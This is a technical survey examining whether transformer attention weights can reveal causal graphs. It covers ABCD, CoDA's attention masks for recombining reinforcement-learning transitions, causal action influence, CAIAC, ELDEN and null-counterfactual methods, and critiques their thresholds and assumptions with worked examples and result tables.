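|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Same in every sequence | New in each context, shared by its examples | Changes between sentences, usually without repeated examples |
| Parents per token | At most one | One, except for the first token | Often several |
| Hidden common causes | None | None | Common, such as the topic or the writer's aim |
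| Transitions | Any token can follow any other | Any token can follow any other | Grammar makes many almost impossible |
| Training | Two matrices, one after the other | No proof that training finds the solution | All weights together |

Even in these small models, a reader has to know which layer to examine. The graph appears in the first layer in one design and in the second layer in the other. The other layer in each design has equally sharp attention patterns, but these copy or match tokens.

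### Testing for independence instead of reading weights

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, do not treat a large weight as an arrow. Their method, ABCD, uses the weights to estimate correlations and then applies a standard algorithm for inferring causal graphs:

1. Run one sequence through a trained model and take the attention matrix $A$ from the last layer.
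2. Calculate $C = AA^\top$ as an estimate of the covariance between the tokens' output vectors, and convert it to correlations.
3. For each pair of tokens, test whether the correlation disappears after controlling for sets of other tokens.
4. Remove the link between any pair that passes as independent at a chosen significance level, then work out the directions of the remaining links where possible.

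The justification is an analogy with a linear causal model, $X = GX + \Lambda U$, where $G$ holds the direct effects, $U$ holds independent noise and $\Lambda$ scales the noise. Solving for $X$ gives $X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda U$. A head's output has the same form, $Z = AV$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $V$ holds the value vectors. Rohekar and colleagues therefore match $V$ with the noise $U$ and $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$, which contains total effects along all paths.

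In a chain where token 1 affects token 2 and token 2 affects token 3, each with strength 0.5, token 3's attention weights are 0.14 on token 1, 0.29 on token 2 and 0.57 on itself. A threshold of 0.1 would add a false direct link from token 1 to token 3. ABCD calculates a correlation of 0.22 between these two tokens, but it falls to exactly zero after controlling for token 2, so the method removes the link.

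The significance level replaces the threshold on raw weights, but someone still has to choose it. Its effect also depends on the sample size, which is not obvious for a single attention matrix. If each dimension of the value vectors counts as a sample, a correlation of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.11 with 64 dimensions but far below 0.001 with 768. Rohekar and colleagues also recommend raising the significance level when ABCD's companion method for explaining predictions finds no explanation, so the level does not act as a fixed error rate.

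ABCD allows for hidden common causes. For example, a viewer's mood might lead to two film choices, neither of which caused the other. ABCD outputs a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that fit the test results. A link with arrowheads at both ends indicates a hidden common cause, and a circle marks an end that the tests cannot determine.

### The assumptions behind ABCD

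Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph is among those the output represents if several conditions hold. Two are standard in causal inference. The causal Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Faithfulness rules out coincidental independence, such as when the effects of two paths cancel exactly. The tests assume linear effects and normally distributed noise. Each output vector must also uniquely identify its input token, and the value vectors must behave like independent noise.

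The assumption about value vectors is the weakest. In general, the covariance of the outputs is $AC_VA^\top$, where $C_V$ is the covariance of the values. It reduces to $AA^\top$ only if the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and equally variable. The paper appeals to the central limit theorem, which explains why sums tend towards a normal distribution but not why different tokens' values would be uncorrelated. Trained models don't meet these conditions. Earlier layers have already mixed information between tokens, and Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator tokens have much shorter value vectors than other tokens.

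If the earlier layers do all the mixing between tokens and each token in the last layer attends only to itself, every output can still identify its token, but $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix. ABCD would then find no links, regardless of the true graph.

Softmax creates another difficulty because its weights are all positive. Every entry in $AA^\top$ is therefore positive too, and no two tokens can be exactly uncorrelated. But two independent causes of the same effect should be uncorrelated, and algorithms of this kind use such cases to work out the direction of arrows. Getting these cases right depends on the significance test treating a small positive correlation as zero.

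The experiments had no known causal graph to compare with. They used ABCD to find small sets of inputs whose removal changes a model's prediction. On 60-token film reviews, ABCD changed BERT's prediction by removing 3.5 tokens on average, while a search based directly on attention weights needed 13.1. On film recommendations, ABCD's sets were smaller than the attention-based ones in about 25% of sessions and larger in 10%. ABCD tries small sets first and checks each by running the model again, which partly explains its success. These results measure how inputs affect the model's prediction, so they don't show whether the inferred arrows match causes in the environment.

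### Masked attention and board games

A follow-up paper, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2024), adapts the method to GPT-style models, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. It divides each row of the attention matrix by the weight that row's token gives itself. In the three-token chain, this turns token 3's weights of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 into 0.25, 0.5 and 1, exactly the total effects on token 3.

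The experiments used models trained on real games of Othello and chess, then tested them on sequences of random legal moves. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when the independence tests gave a clear-cut graph, although a clear-cut graph can still have the wrong arrows.

Attention sinks would distort this calculation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes an eight-layer Othello model in which some heads, including one in the last layer, attend only to the first move. If a later move's attention weight is 0.9 on the first move and 0.02 on itself, dividing 0.9 by 0.02 gives a total effect of 45. The first move would appear to be a strong cause of the later one, even if the head was inactive.

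Citing earlier work on "over-squashing", Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) also object in *Causal Process Models* that when attention compresses information from many tokens, the result can lose sensitivity to individual ones. This may break a causal chain inside the model even though the chain exists in the world. Their model of colliding objects replaces attention with explicit connections that are either on or off at each moment.

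## CoDA: reading a causal graph off attention weights in simulated worlds

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) presents CoDA, a method that creates extra training data for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. CoDA applies a threshold to attention weights to build a causal graph of which objects in a simulated world can affect each other at a given moment. In one of these worlds, the simulator supplies the true connections, so Pitis and colleagues could check the graph against them.

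### Recombining recorded experience

An agent's experience consists of transitions, each recording a state, an action and the next state. Agents often need many transitions, and in fields such as medicine collecting them can be expensive or unethical. CoDA makes more use of existing transitions by exploiting how rarely objects interact. In billiards, any ball may hit any other during a game, but at a given instant most balls are rolling or resting by themselves.

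Suppose in one recorded transition ball A rolls along the left cushion while ball B rests in a corner. In another, A rests and B rolls across the far end. If neither ball affected the other in either transition, we can combine A's part of the first with B's part of the second. This gives an unrecorded transition in which both balls roll and which fits the laws of motion.

With $n$ transitions that each split into the same $m$ independent groups, there are $n^m$ possible combinations. Pitis and colleagues give the example of 2,000 transitions in a world of four objects. If 80% of the transitions involve no collision, those 1,600 allow $1600^4$ combinations, or about 6.5 trillion. These samples contain no new observations, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) initially objected that they contain no new information. However, CoDA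 adds the knowledge that certain objects were independent, which an agent would otherwise have to learn from examples.

### Local causal graphs

A causal graph for such a world has arrows from parts of the current state and action to the parts of the next state they influence. An ordinary, global graph includes an arrow if the influence is possible in any situation, however rare. Any two billiard balls can collide, so the global graph connects every ball to every other, and no ball counts as independent.

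Pitis and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a two-armed robot. Its state and action each have a left part and a right part. Because the arms can touch, the global graph has eight arrows, one from each of these four parts to each arm's next state. When the arms are too far apart to touch, each arm's next state depends only on its own current state and action. The local causal graph then has only four arrows and splits into two disconnected halves, so CoDA can recombine the arms' movements.

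Let $f^i(v, u)$ be the next value of component $i$, where $v$ lists the current values of all state and action components and $u$ is random noise. For a set of situations $\mathcal{L}$, the local graph has an arrow from component $j$ to component $i$ if two situations in $\mathcal{L}$ differ only in component $j$ and give different values of $f^i$ for the same noise. If $\mathcal{L}$ contains every possible situation, the result is the global graph.

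The choice of $\mathcal{L}$ can hide a dependence. Pitis and colleagues describe two rooms, one of which is icy. Within either room the floor never changes, so the graph has no arrow from the floor to anything else. But a movement recorded on ice does not belong in a transition from the dry room. They prove that groups independent in two sets of situations remain independent in the combined set if the same equations govern their movement in both. CoDA checks only for independence and assumes the equations match.

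### From attention to swapped objects

CoDA needs a mask, which is a table of zeros and ones that marks the active connections in a particular state. If the simulator does not supply the mask, CoDA estimates it with a transformer:

1. Train a transformer with one attention head per layer to predict the next state. Each object is one input, and the action is another.
2. Run a recorded state and action through the transformer and multiply the attention matrices of all its layers.
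3. Count every entry above a threshold $\tau$ as a connection.
4. Put objects that are linked, directly or through other objects, in the same group.
5. Take two transitions that have a separate group in common, and copy that group's current state, action and next state from one transition into the other.
6. Compute the mask for the new state and action, and discard the new transition if the group is no longer separate.

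The last step is necessary because a swap can place two objects in contact. A ball from one transition might end up right in front of a ball from another, and the recorded next states would then be wrong for both.

As in attention rollout, multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route from one object to another, then sums the results across routes. Suppose A's weight on B is 0.2 in the second layer, and B's weight on C is 0.2 in the first. If there is no other route, the score for C's influence on A is 0.04. A threshold of 0.02 would keep this connection, but 0.05 would drop it. Unlike rollout, CoDA adds no identity matrix, and the layers that Pitis and colleagues describe do not pass their inputs through unchanged.

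The grouping step makes some errors harmless. If A, B and C all affect one another and the mask misses the link between A and C, the three still form one group because A and C are both linked to B. The direction of a link also does not matter, because objects linked in either direction go in the same group.

### The product as an approximate Jacobian

The case for multiplying attention matrices comes from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If a small change in object B changes the next state of object A, the corresponding derivative is not zero. Where the derivatives exist, Pitis and colleagues therefore define the true mask as the set of non-zero entries in the Jacobian of the world's transition function.

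For an ordinary feed-forward network, there is a simple upper bound on the Jacobian. If the slope of each neuron's activation function is at most 1, then

$$|J| \le |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}|$$

where the $W^{(\ell)}$ are the layers' weight matrices with every entry made positive. Suppose an input reaches an output by two routes, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 1 and −4. If both neurons have a slope of 1, the derivative is 6 − 4 = 2, while the bound is 6 + 4 = 10. The bound can be too high, but if it is zero the input cannot affect the output.

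CoDA's transformer version replaces the weight matrices with attention matrices. The product of these matrices is not an upper bound, although the paper's main text still describes it as one. The attention weight is only one factor in the effect of a small input change, as the earlier derivative of an attention head shows. The product leaves out how strongly the value vector responds to the input, which can be large because CoDA computes the value vectors with a small neural network. For example, if the attention weight is 0.01 and the value changes by 100 for each unit of input, the derivative is 1 even when the attention weights stay fixed.

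The product also leaves out changes in the attention weights. Besides the terms derived earlier, the full derivative in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) includes the effect of a position's own vector on its query, which can shift its attention among all the inputs. The product can therefore miss a connection entirely. Suppose object A takes in information from B in the first layer, and this information determines whether A attends to C or D in the second. If A gives itself no weight in the second layer, and C and D took in nothing from B, the product scores B's influence on A as zero, even though changing B would change A's predicted next state.

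*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the derivatives of dot-product attention can be arbitrarily large, so a matrix whose entries are at most 1 cannot bound them in general. Limiting the inputs does bound the derivatives, but the bound may be far above 1.

Even the transformer's exact Jacobian would describe the transformer and not the world. This is the difference between functional importance and an environmental cause. The two coincide if the state is complete and the transformer predicts correctly for every small change to it, including changes that never occur in the data. Low error on recorded data does not guarantee this. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked how CoDA would handle two variables that are correlated only because they share a cause, and noted that the method has no guarantee of finding the causal graph. (The reviewer later raised the paper's score after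 the authors' reply, but still wanted more discussion of how CoDA finds the graph.)

### Testing the mask against true connections

Pitis and colleagues tested the mask in a modified version of Spriteworld in which four shapes move around a flat canvas and collide. They extended the simulator to report which components affected which others at each step. They trained the transformer on 40,000 transitions from an agent acting at random, with another 10,000 for validation, and never showed it the true connections. They then varied the threshold over its whole range on held-out data.

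The attention mask's AUC in Spriteworld averaged 0.97 over five runs. A rival method scored only 0.66, although it had a better mathematical justification. It mixed the predictions of several feed-forward networks and applied the bound above to each network. The bound for the whole mixture was not strict either, because it ignored changes in the mixing proportions. The rival did well in two simpler worlds, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.91, but in Spriteworld it missed the effect of actions on the shapes. The attention mask's success in Spriteworld is therefore an empirical result that the Jacobian argument does little to explain.

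An AUC of 0.97 is less impressive if the test counted each object's connection to its own next state, which is present at every step. The paper's description of the true connections appears to include these self-connections. If two of the four objects collided in 20% of steps, and ignoring the action, a score that ranked every self-connection at the top and all other pairs at random would have an AUC of about 0.95 without being able to detect collisions. A separate AUC for pairs of different objects would have been more informative, since only connections between different objects affect the grouping.

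The training experiments are indirect evidence that the mask was useful. Agents had to move between one and four of the shapes to target positions, and CoDA increased their stored transitions about eightfold. Agents using the learned mask improved faster early in training than agents without CoDA, and kept their lead. Agents using the simulator's true mask did best on every task, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledge a sizable gap between the two masks. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

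### Results in Pong

The Pong experiment used a fixed set of recorded transitions, and the agent could not collect more. The game has three objects, the ball and two paddles. Pitis and colleagues had no true mask for it, so they trained a two-layer transformer on each dataset and used its attention instead. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Recorded transitions | Recorded data only | With equal recombined data | With three times as much recombined data | With the transformer's own predictions |
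|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 12.2 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 17.4 |
| 75,000 | 43.2 | 73.4 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 25.9 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 44.2 |

(The last column averages five random seeds and the others ten.)

Adding an equal amount of recombined data to 25,000 recorded transitions raised the success rate from 13.2% to 43.8%, about the same rate as with 75,000 recorded transitions. Overall, Pitis and colleagues estimate that CoDA helped about as much as doubling the recorded data, though the benefit shrank as the dataset grew.

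In the last column, the same transformer generated the extra data by predicting next states. Performance fell at every dataset size, by more than half at 100,000 transitions. So a transformer can be too inaccurate to simulate a game and still have useful attention weights. CoDA uses the transformer only to decide what to swap, and takes the movements from recorded data. A stronger model of the game, built from seven networks, raised success to 18.5% at 25,000 transitions but made little difference at 250,000.

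The whole procedure helped in Pong, but these results do not show how much the attention mask contributed. The ball touches a paddle only occasionally, so even a mask that treated the three objects as always independent would probably be right at most steps. Pitis and colleagues did not test such a mask in Pong, but they did in Spriteworld, where they trained a network to predict movement from 2,000 transitions. Swapping objects without regard to collisions gave slightly better predictions than no swapping, which they attribute to the randomness discouraging the network from memorising its data. Swapping with the true mask did much better, so correct grouping clearly helped, but this experiment did not test attention.

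### How Pitis and colleagues set each cut-off

| Task | How CoDA found connections | Cut-off | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spriteworld | Attention | 0.05 | Accuracy and F1 on validation data |
| Pong | Attention | 0.02 | By inspection |
| Two robot tasks | Hand-written rule | 10 cm | Knowledge of the task |

Choosing the 0.05 threshold in Spriteworld required knowing the true connections for the validation data. A simulator that provides these connections can also provide the mask directly, so this method is available mainly where attention weights are not needed.

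For Pong, Pitis and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.02 because it "seemed to produce reasonable results". They note that cross-validation would have been more principled and call the experiment's settings in general "rather arbitrary". Each row of the product still sums to 1, so with four inputs (three objects and an action) an equal share would be 0.25. The threshold therefore keeps any input with more than 8% of an equal share.

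The two robot tasks used a distance rule instead of attention. In one task, a robot arm pushes a block to a target, and in the other it slides two pucks that can bounce off a railing. The rule treated the gripper and an object as independent whenever they were more than 10 cm apart, a generous margin given that the blocks are 5 cm wide. CoDA roughly halved the experience the agent needed in both tasks. This supports recombining independent objects, but it is not evidence that attention can identify which objects are independent.

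### Missed and spurious connections

If the mask misses a connection between two objects, CoDA can create a transition that could never happen. Suppose the ball bounces off a paddle, but the mask omits the connection between them. CoDA may then swap in a paddle recorded at the other end of its range. In the new transition the ball reverses direction in empty space, and an agent that trains on it may learn that the ball comes back whether or not the paddle is there.

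Checking the mask again after the swap does not catch this error. The ball and the paddle are far apart in the new state, so even a perfect mask would mark them as independent, and CoDA would accept the transition. The second check catches only interactions that the swap creates. If it misses one, the ball may pass through a paddle.

A spurious connection does much less harm. If the ball and both paddles are independent in two transitions, there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to combine them, of which six are new. A false connection between the ball and one paddle makes CoDA swap the two together, which leaves $2^2 = 4$ combinations, of which two are new. All four are still valid. Enough spurious connections would put everything in a single group and leave nothing to swap, but the agent would then just train on the recorded data.

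Pitis and colleagues say much the same of their 10 cm rule, writing that it needs high precision, or few false positives, and that recall matters less. Their rule identifies independent pairs, so a false positive is a missed connection. In terms of detecting connections, they want high recall and tolerate low precision.

Suppose 10 of 100 pairs of objects interact. A cautious rule connects all 10, plus 30 pairs that don't interact, while a balanced rule connects 8 of the 10, plus 2 that don't.

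| Rule | Missed connections | Spurious connections | Recall for connections | Precision for connections | F1 for connections | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 96% |

The cautious rule never creates an impossible transition, and its precision in detecting independence is 1. But accuracy and F1 are both higher for the balanced rule, and F1 is higher even when independence is the positive class. Pitis and colleagues monitored these two measures to choose a threshold of 0.05 in Spriteworld. Both measures give missed and false connections similar weight, although missed connections do much more damage. A safer procedure would set a limit on missed connections and then choose the highest threshold that stays within it. The threshold cannot be zero, because softmax weights are always positive and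 every object would then be connected to every other.

Pitis and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted mask could create "causally invalid data that hurts agent performance". Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues later reported this outcome in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024), when they applied CoDA's attention mask to simulated robots.

### Problems that a perfect mask would not solve

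Recombined data can hurt the agent's performance even when every connection is right. The NeurIPS meta-review points out that selecting independent objects lowers the share of examples with interactions, so the agent may perform worse when objects do interact. In Pong at 25,000 transitions, success fell from 43.8% to 38.4% as the ratio of recombined to recorded data rose from one to five. Pitis and colleagues attribute such declines to the changed mix of data.

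Another concern in the meta-review is whether all the new states could occur. Two billiard balls might each move in a way that is possible on its own, although no opening shot could produce both movements at once. The recombined transition would then correctly describe what follows from a state that never arises. Training on such states may waste effort, but unlike a missed connection, it does not teach the agent false physics.

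CoDA also cannot separate objects that share a cause. If a gripper pushes two boxes at once, all three belong to one group, even though the boxes do not affect each other. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction by replacing swaps with a learned model that predicts each object from its own causes. The model can predict the outcomes of new combinations of states and actions, as long as each object's causes resemble ones in the data.

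They tested this by training a simulated robot on recordings in which it had swept only one box, then having it sweep two boxes to the same side of a table. With one learning algorithm, success rose from 0.7% on the recorded data to 38.7% with *MoCoDA*'s data, and to 84.0% when that data covered the boxes' possible positions more evenly. However, *MoCoDA* takes the mask as given and treats discovering connections as a separate, open problem.

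## Testing attention as a detector of what an agent controls

CoDA's attention mask worked well for colliding shapes, but Pitis and colleagues switched to a distance rule for their robot arms. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) tested attention on a narrower task, detecting the states in which a robot's action can affect a particular object. An arm can push a cup only when the cup is within reach, so the local causal graph has an arrow from the action to the cup's next state only in those states.

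### Causal action influence

Seitzer and colleagues define an agent as in control of an object if a different action could have changed the object's next state. This definition classifies states rather than actions, so an arm close to a cup is in control of it even if it moves away, because another action would have knocked the cup over.

Their score, causal action influence, is the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state, given the current state $s$. Let $p_a$ be the forecast for the object's next state when we know that the action is $a$, and $\bar{p}$ the forecast when we don't know the action. The score averages the difference between the two forecasts over actions:

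$$C(s) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{KL}(p_a \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the chance that the rule for drawing actions picks $a$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. (For continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral.)

Suppose an arm has four equally likely moves, one of which pushes a block. Without knowing the move, we expect the block to shift with probability 1/4. The divergence is ln 4 = 1.39 for the pushing move and ln(4/3) = 0.29 for each of the others, so the score is 0.56. If the block is out of reach, it stays put whatever the arm does, and the score is 0. A block on a shaking table is hard to predict, but that alone does not raise the score, because it is equally hard to predict for every action.

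To estimate the score, Seitzer and colleagues:

1. train a neural network on recorded transitions to predict the object's next position, as a normal distribution, from the state and action;
2. draw 64 random actions for the state in question and make a prediction for each;
3. average the 64 distributions, which gives the forecast without knowledge of the action;
4. average the divergence of each prediction from that forecast;
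5. classify the agent as in control if the result exceeds a threshold.

The threshold must be above zero because a trained network, unlike a perfect model, predicts slightly different outcomes for different actions even when the object is far away. Sampling can also miss rare influences. If only one action in 100 would move the object, there is a 53% chance that none of the 64 sampled actions will.

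Seitzer and colleagues draw the actions uniformly at random and assume that the model sees the complete state, so no hidden factor can affect both the action and the outcome. They prove that the yes-or-no answer about control is the same under any rule for choosing actions that gives every action some chance. The size of the score depends on the rule, however, so a threshold chosen for one rule may not suit another.

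This procedure intervenes on a learned model by changing the action, keeping the state fixed and measuring the change in the prediction. Like CoDA's mask, its result describes the model and matches the world only as far as the model predicts correctly. The attention method also needs a learned model, but it takes the attention weights from a single run without changing any input.

### The detection test

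The test used two simulated worlds. In the sliding task, an agent moves along a line and must hit an object hard enough to send it to a target. To determine whether the agent could influence the object in each state, the simulator applied full acceleration in both directions and checked whether the agent hit the object. In the pick-and-place task, a robot arm lifts an object from a table. Its dynamics are too complicated to determine influence exactly, so Seitzer and colleagues estimated how far the gripper could move in one step and checked whether the object lay in that range.

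To get a score from attention, they trained a transformer to predict the object's next position from the agent's state, the object's state and the action. They multiplied the attention matrices of all the layers, as in CoDA, and used the entry from the action to the object as the score. They also tried two simpler scores, entropy (how unpredictable the object's next position is) and whether the simulator reported contact.

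In the table below, average precision summarises precision over all thresholds. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of positive cases. F1 is the highest value achieved at any threshold.

| Score | Sliding: AUC | Sliding: average precision | Sliding: best F1 | Pick-and-place: AUC | Pick-and-place: average precision | Pick-and-place: best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
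| Causal action influence | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Entropy | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Contact | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Attention | 0.42 ± 0.31 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.46 ± 0.06 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.00 |

(The ± figures show the spread over five training runs. For causal action influence and entropy, the spread was at most 0.01.)

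Attention's F1 of 0.62 on pick-and-place looks respectable, but a detector that answers "yes" every time would get the same result. According to the paper's supplement, the agent was in control in 45.3% of the test states. Answering "yes" every time therefore gives a precision of 0.453 and a recall of 1, and we can calculate

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.453 \times 1}{0.453 + 1} = 0.62$$

A low enough threshold always produces this answer, so any score would get a best F1 of at least 0.62 on this test. This would also explain why the figure did not vary between training runs. The average precision of 0.44 is also about what a random ranking would achieve.

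On the sliding task, the spread of 0.31 is more informative than the average AUC of 0.42. The five transformers must have differed greatly, and at least some of them ranked states in which the agent had control below the others. If the rankings were reliably reversed, we could flip them, but we can't tell whether a particular transformer's ranking is reversed without knowing the true answers.

The sliding results also show that selection can be poor despite a high AUC when positive cases are rare. The same reasoning about "yes" answers implies that the agent was in control in at most about 10% of the sliding test states. Ranking the states by entropy gave an AUC of 0.96, but no threshold gave an F1 above about 0.50.

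The approximate ground-truth labels for pick-and-place cannot explain attention's failure, since causal action influence reached 0.97 against the same labels. But the comparison was not perfectly even, because Seitzer and colleagues left one of the simulator's variables out of the transformer's inputs. This was the object's position relative to the gripper, which they omitted because it belongs to neither the agent nor the object alone. The transformer could still learn to compute it from the positions of the gripper and the object.

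Causal action influence also makes errors. It sometimes gave low scores when the gripper hovered near the object without touching it, even though the movement range suggested that the arm could have reached it. Seitzer and colleagues expect a better model to reduce these errors.

They then used the score in training without a threshold, giving the agent a bonus proportional to it. With no other reward, the agent learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the bonus to the ordinary task reward, the agent reached a 60% success rate about four times faster. A flat bonus for every state above a threshold worked less well. *CAIMAN* (2025) later used the same kind of bonus for robots that walk and push objects.

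### Recombining kitchen demonstrations

Recombining recorded data requires a yes-or-no decision about each object. Armengol Urpí and colleagues, including one of the 2021 authors, replaced CoDA's attention mask with causal action influence. Their method, CAIAC, swaps in recordings of any object whose score is at or below a threshold. It assumes that objects rarely affect one another, so it needs to detect only the robot's influence. That assumption is reasonable for a kitchen, where a kettle seldom moves a cupboard door, but would be wrong for billiards, where the balls move one another.

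The test used demonstrations in which a person controlled a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. The demonstrations cover only a few sequences of tasks, so the states of unrelated objects are correlated. For example, if the light is on only when the microwave is open, a robot trained on these demonstrations may fail when the light is on and the microwave is closed.

A small experiment was designed to create this problem. The sliding cabinet was always open in the microwave demonstrations and always closed in the kettle demonstrations. At test time, it was closed for both tasks. The robot could still move the kettle with every method. With CAIAC, it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle, but with CoDA's attention mask, its success rate on the microwave was only about 0.2. Without recombined data, the robot failed to open the microwave.

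The full experiment covered six tasks, and each unrelated object had a 50% chance of starting in a random state. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs. "Attention, action only" uses attention weights but, like CAIAC, ignores influences between objects.

| Task | Causal action influence | Attention, all connections (CoDA) | Attention, action only | No recombined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
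| Kettle | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Microwave | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Bottom burner | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Sliding cabinet | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Light switch | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinged cabinet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The action-only column gives the fairest comparison because that version makes the same simplifying assumption as CAIAC. It did no better than CoDA, which suggests that the assumption alone does not explain CAIAC's lead over CoDA. Scores on the last three tasks are low because no demonstration begins with any of them. The data therefore lacks examples of how to do these tasks from the robot's starting position, and better recombination cannot supply the missing movements.

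Armengol Urpí and colleagues also checked whether the recombined data were physically possible. They set the simulator to the start of each recombined sequence, replayed the recorded actions 50 times and compared the outcomes with the recombined ending. Most of CAIAC's endings were likely under the simulator, unlike most of those from the other methods. All the methods made the data more varied. The original data covered 30% of the possible combinations of object states (with each object's state reduced to two categories), and CAIAC's data covered 52%. CoDA, which used the attention mask, covered 48%, but many of its new combinations were physically impossible.

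In another task, a robot had to push two blocks to targets, and the test situations resembled the training data. Training with the attention-based data led to worse performance than training on the recorded data alone. CAIAC helped when data were scarce, but a learned simulator of the task helped more.

### How each method got its threshold

Armengol Urpí and colleagues used the same search to choose a threshold for every method. This matters because a badly chosen threshold could have made attention look worse than it is. They trained ten models per method. For each candidate threshold, they trained three robots with each model, 30 in total, and they kept the threshold with the highest average success on the final task.

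This search gives no method an advantage, but it would be hard to carry out on a real robot because it chooses the threshold by trial and error. People use recorded data when trial and error is expensive.

The thresholds for causal action influence were 0.05 for pushing blocks, 2.0 for lifting cubes and 0.2 for the kitchen (or 0.3, according to a figure caption). Even a better score can therefore need a threshold 40 times higher in one task than in another. The thresholds for attention varied less, from 0.15 to 0.3, but were far above the 0.05 and 0.02 that Pitis and colleagues used.

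Lowering the threshold until everything is connected would not have made attention useful in the kitchen, because the robot would then learn from the recorded data alone. That works badly, as the last column of the table shows.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues also compared the ten models on the block-pushing task, where they assumed the robot had no influence beyond 7 cm. Causal action influence had an AUC of about 0.9, and a given threshold produced similar error rates in every model. Attention was inaccurate and varied greatly between transformers. A threshold chosen for one transformer may therefore fail on another with the same design and training data.

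### Derivatives and removed objects

Causal action influence covers only what an action changes directly. After a robot puts a pot on a stove, the stove heats the food without further action. Finding that connection requires a graph that includes objects' effects on one another.

Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *ELDEN*, look for such connections with derivatives. They train a network to predict each object's next state and count object $i$ as influencing object $j$ if

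$$\left|\frac{\partial \hat{p}(s'_j)}{\partial s_i}\right| \ge \epsilon$$

where $\hat{p}(s'_j)$ is the probability the network gives to the next state that actually occurred. During training, a penalty on the size of the derivatives discourages the network from responding to inputs it does not need.

They compared this method with attention from a network of the same design and a score they call pCMI, which measures how much less probable the actual next state becomes when object $i$ is left out of the network's input. The tests used two grid worlds, in which an agent thaws a fish or washes a car, and a simulated kitchen with a robot arm.

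| World | AUC: derivatives | AUC: pCMI | AUC: attention | Best F1: derivatives | Best F1: pCMI | Best F1: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Car wash | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Kitchen | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Derivatives had the highest AUC in every world but never the best F1. Attention had the best F1 on thawing, 0.63, so it was of some use there. But part of that score may not reflect an ability to detect what the agent controls, because another method reached an F1 of 0.40 on thawing with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

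The advantage of derivatives also depended on the penalty. Without it, their AUC fell to 0.57 on thawing and 0.54 on the car wash, below attention's 0.65 and 0.66. The main results correspond to the best penalty setting for each world, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance.

Hu and colleagues used the detected connections to encourage exploration. They trained several networks and rewarded the agent for reaching states where the networks differed on which connections were active. Of the methods tested, only theirs learned to complete the car wash, the kitchen and a simplified version of Minecraft. An agent that received a bonus for causal action influence failed at all three.

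The threshold $\epsilon$ remained a weakness. Setting it too high removes every connection from every network's output, and setting it too low keeps them all. Either way the networks no longer disagree, so the bonus disappears. Hu and colleagues found that a poor choice "could cause catastrophic failure" on the car wash, and suggested setting the threshold automatically as a next step.

In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) detect interactions by asking what would have happened if an object had been absent. If removing a red ball would have changed a blue ball's path, the two interacted. They train a network to make predictions when some objects are missing, then use it to estimate how probable the blue ball's actual movement is with and without the red ball. This method also needs a threshold for the difference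 between the two estimates.

They compared it with attention and derivatives in several simulated worlds. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on tests weighted so that half the cases were interactions. Always giving the same answer would therefore be wrong 50% of the time.

| World | Attention | Derivatives | Removing the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spriteworld, 2 objects | 28.6 | 13.7 | 4.5 |
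| Spriteworld, 6 objects | 18.4 | 24.0 | 7.4 |
| Kitchen | 21.8 | 34.6 | 7.2 |
| Air hockey | 39.8 | 47.5 | 11.3 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 43.7 | 40.9 | 5.1 |

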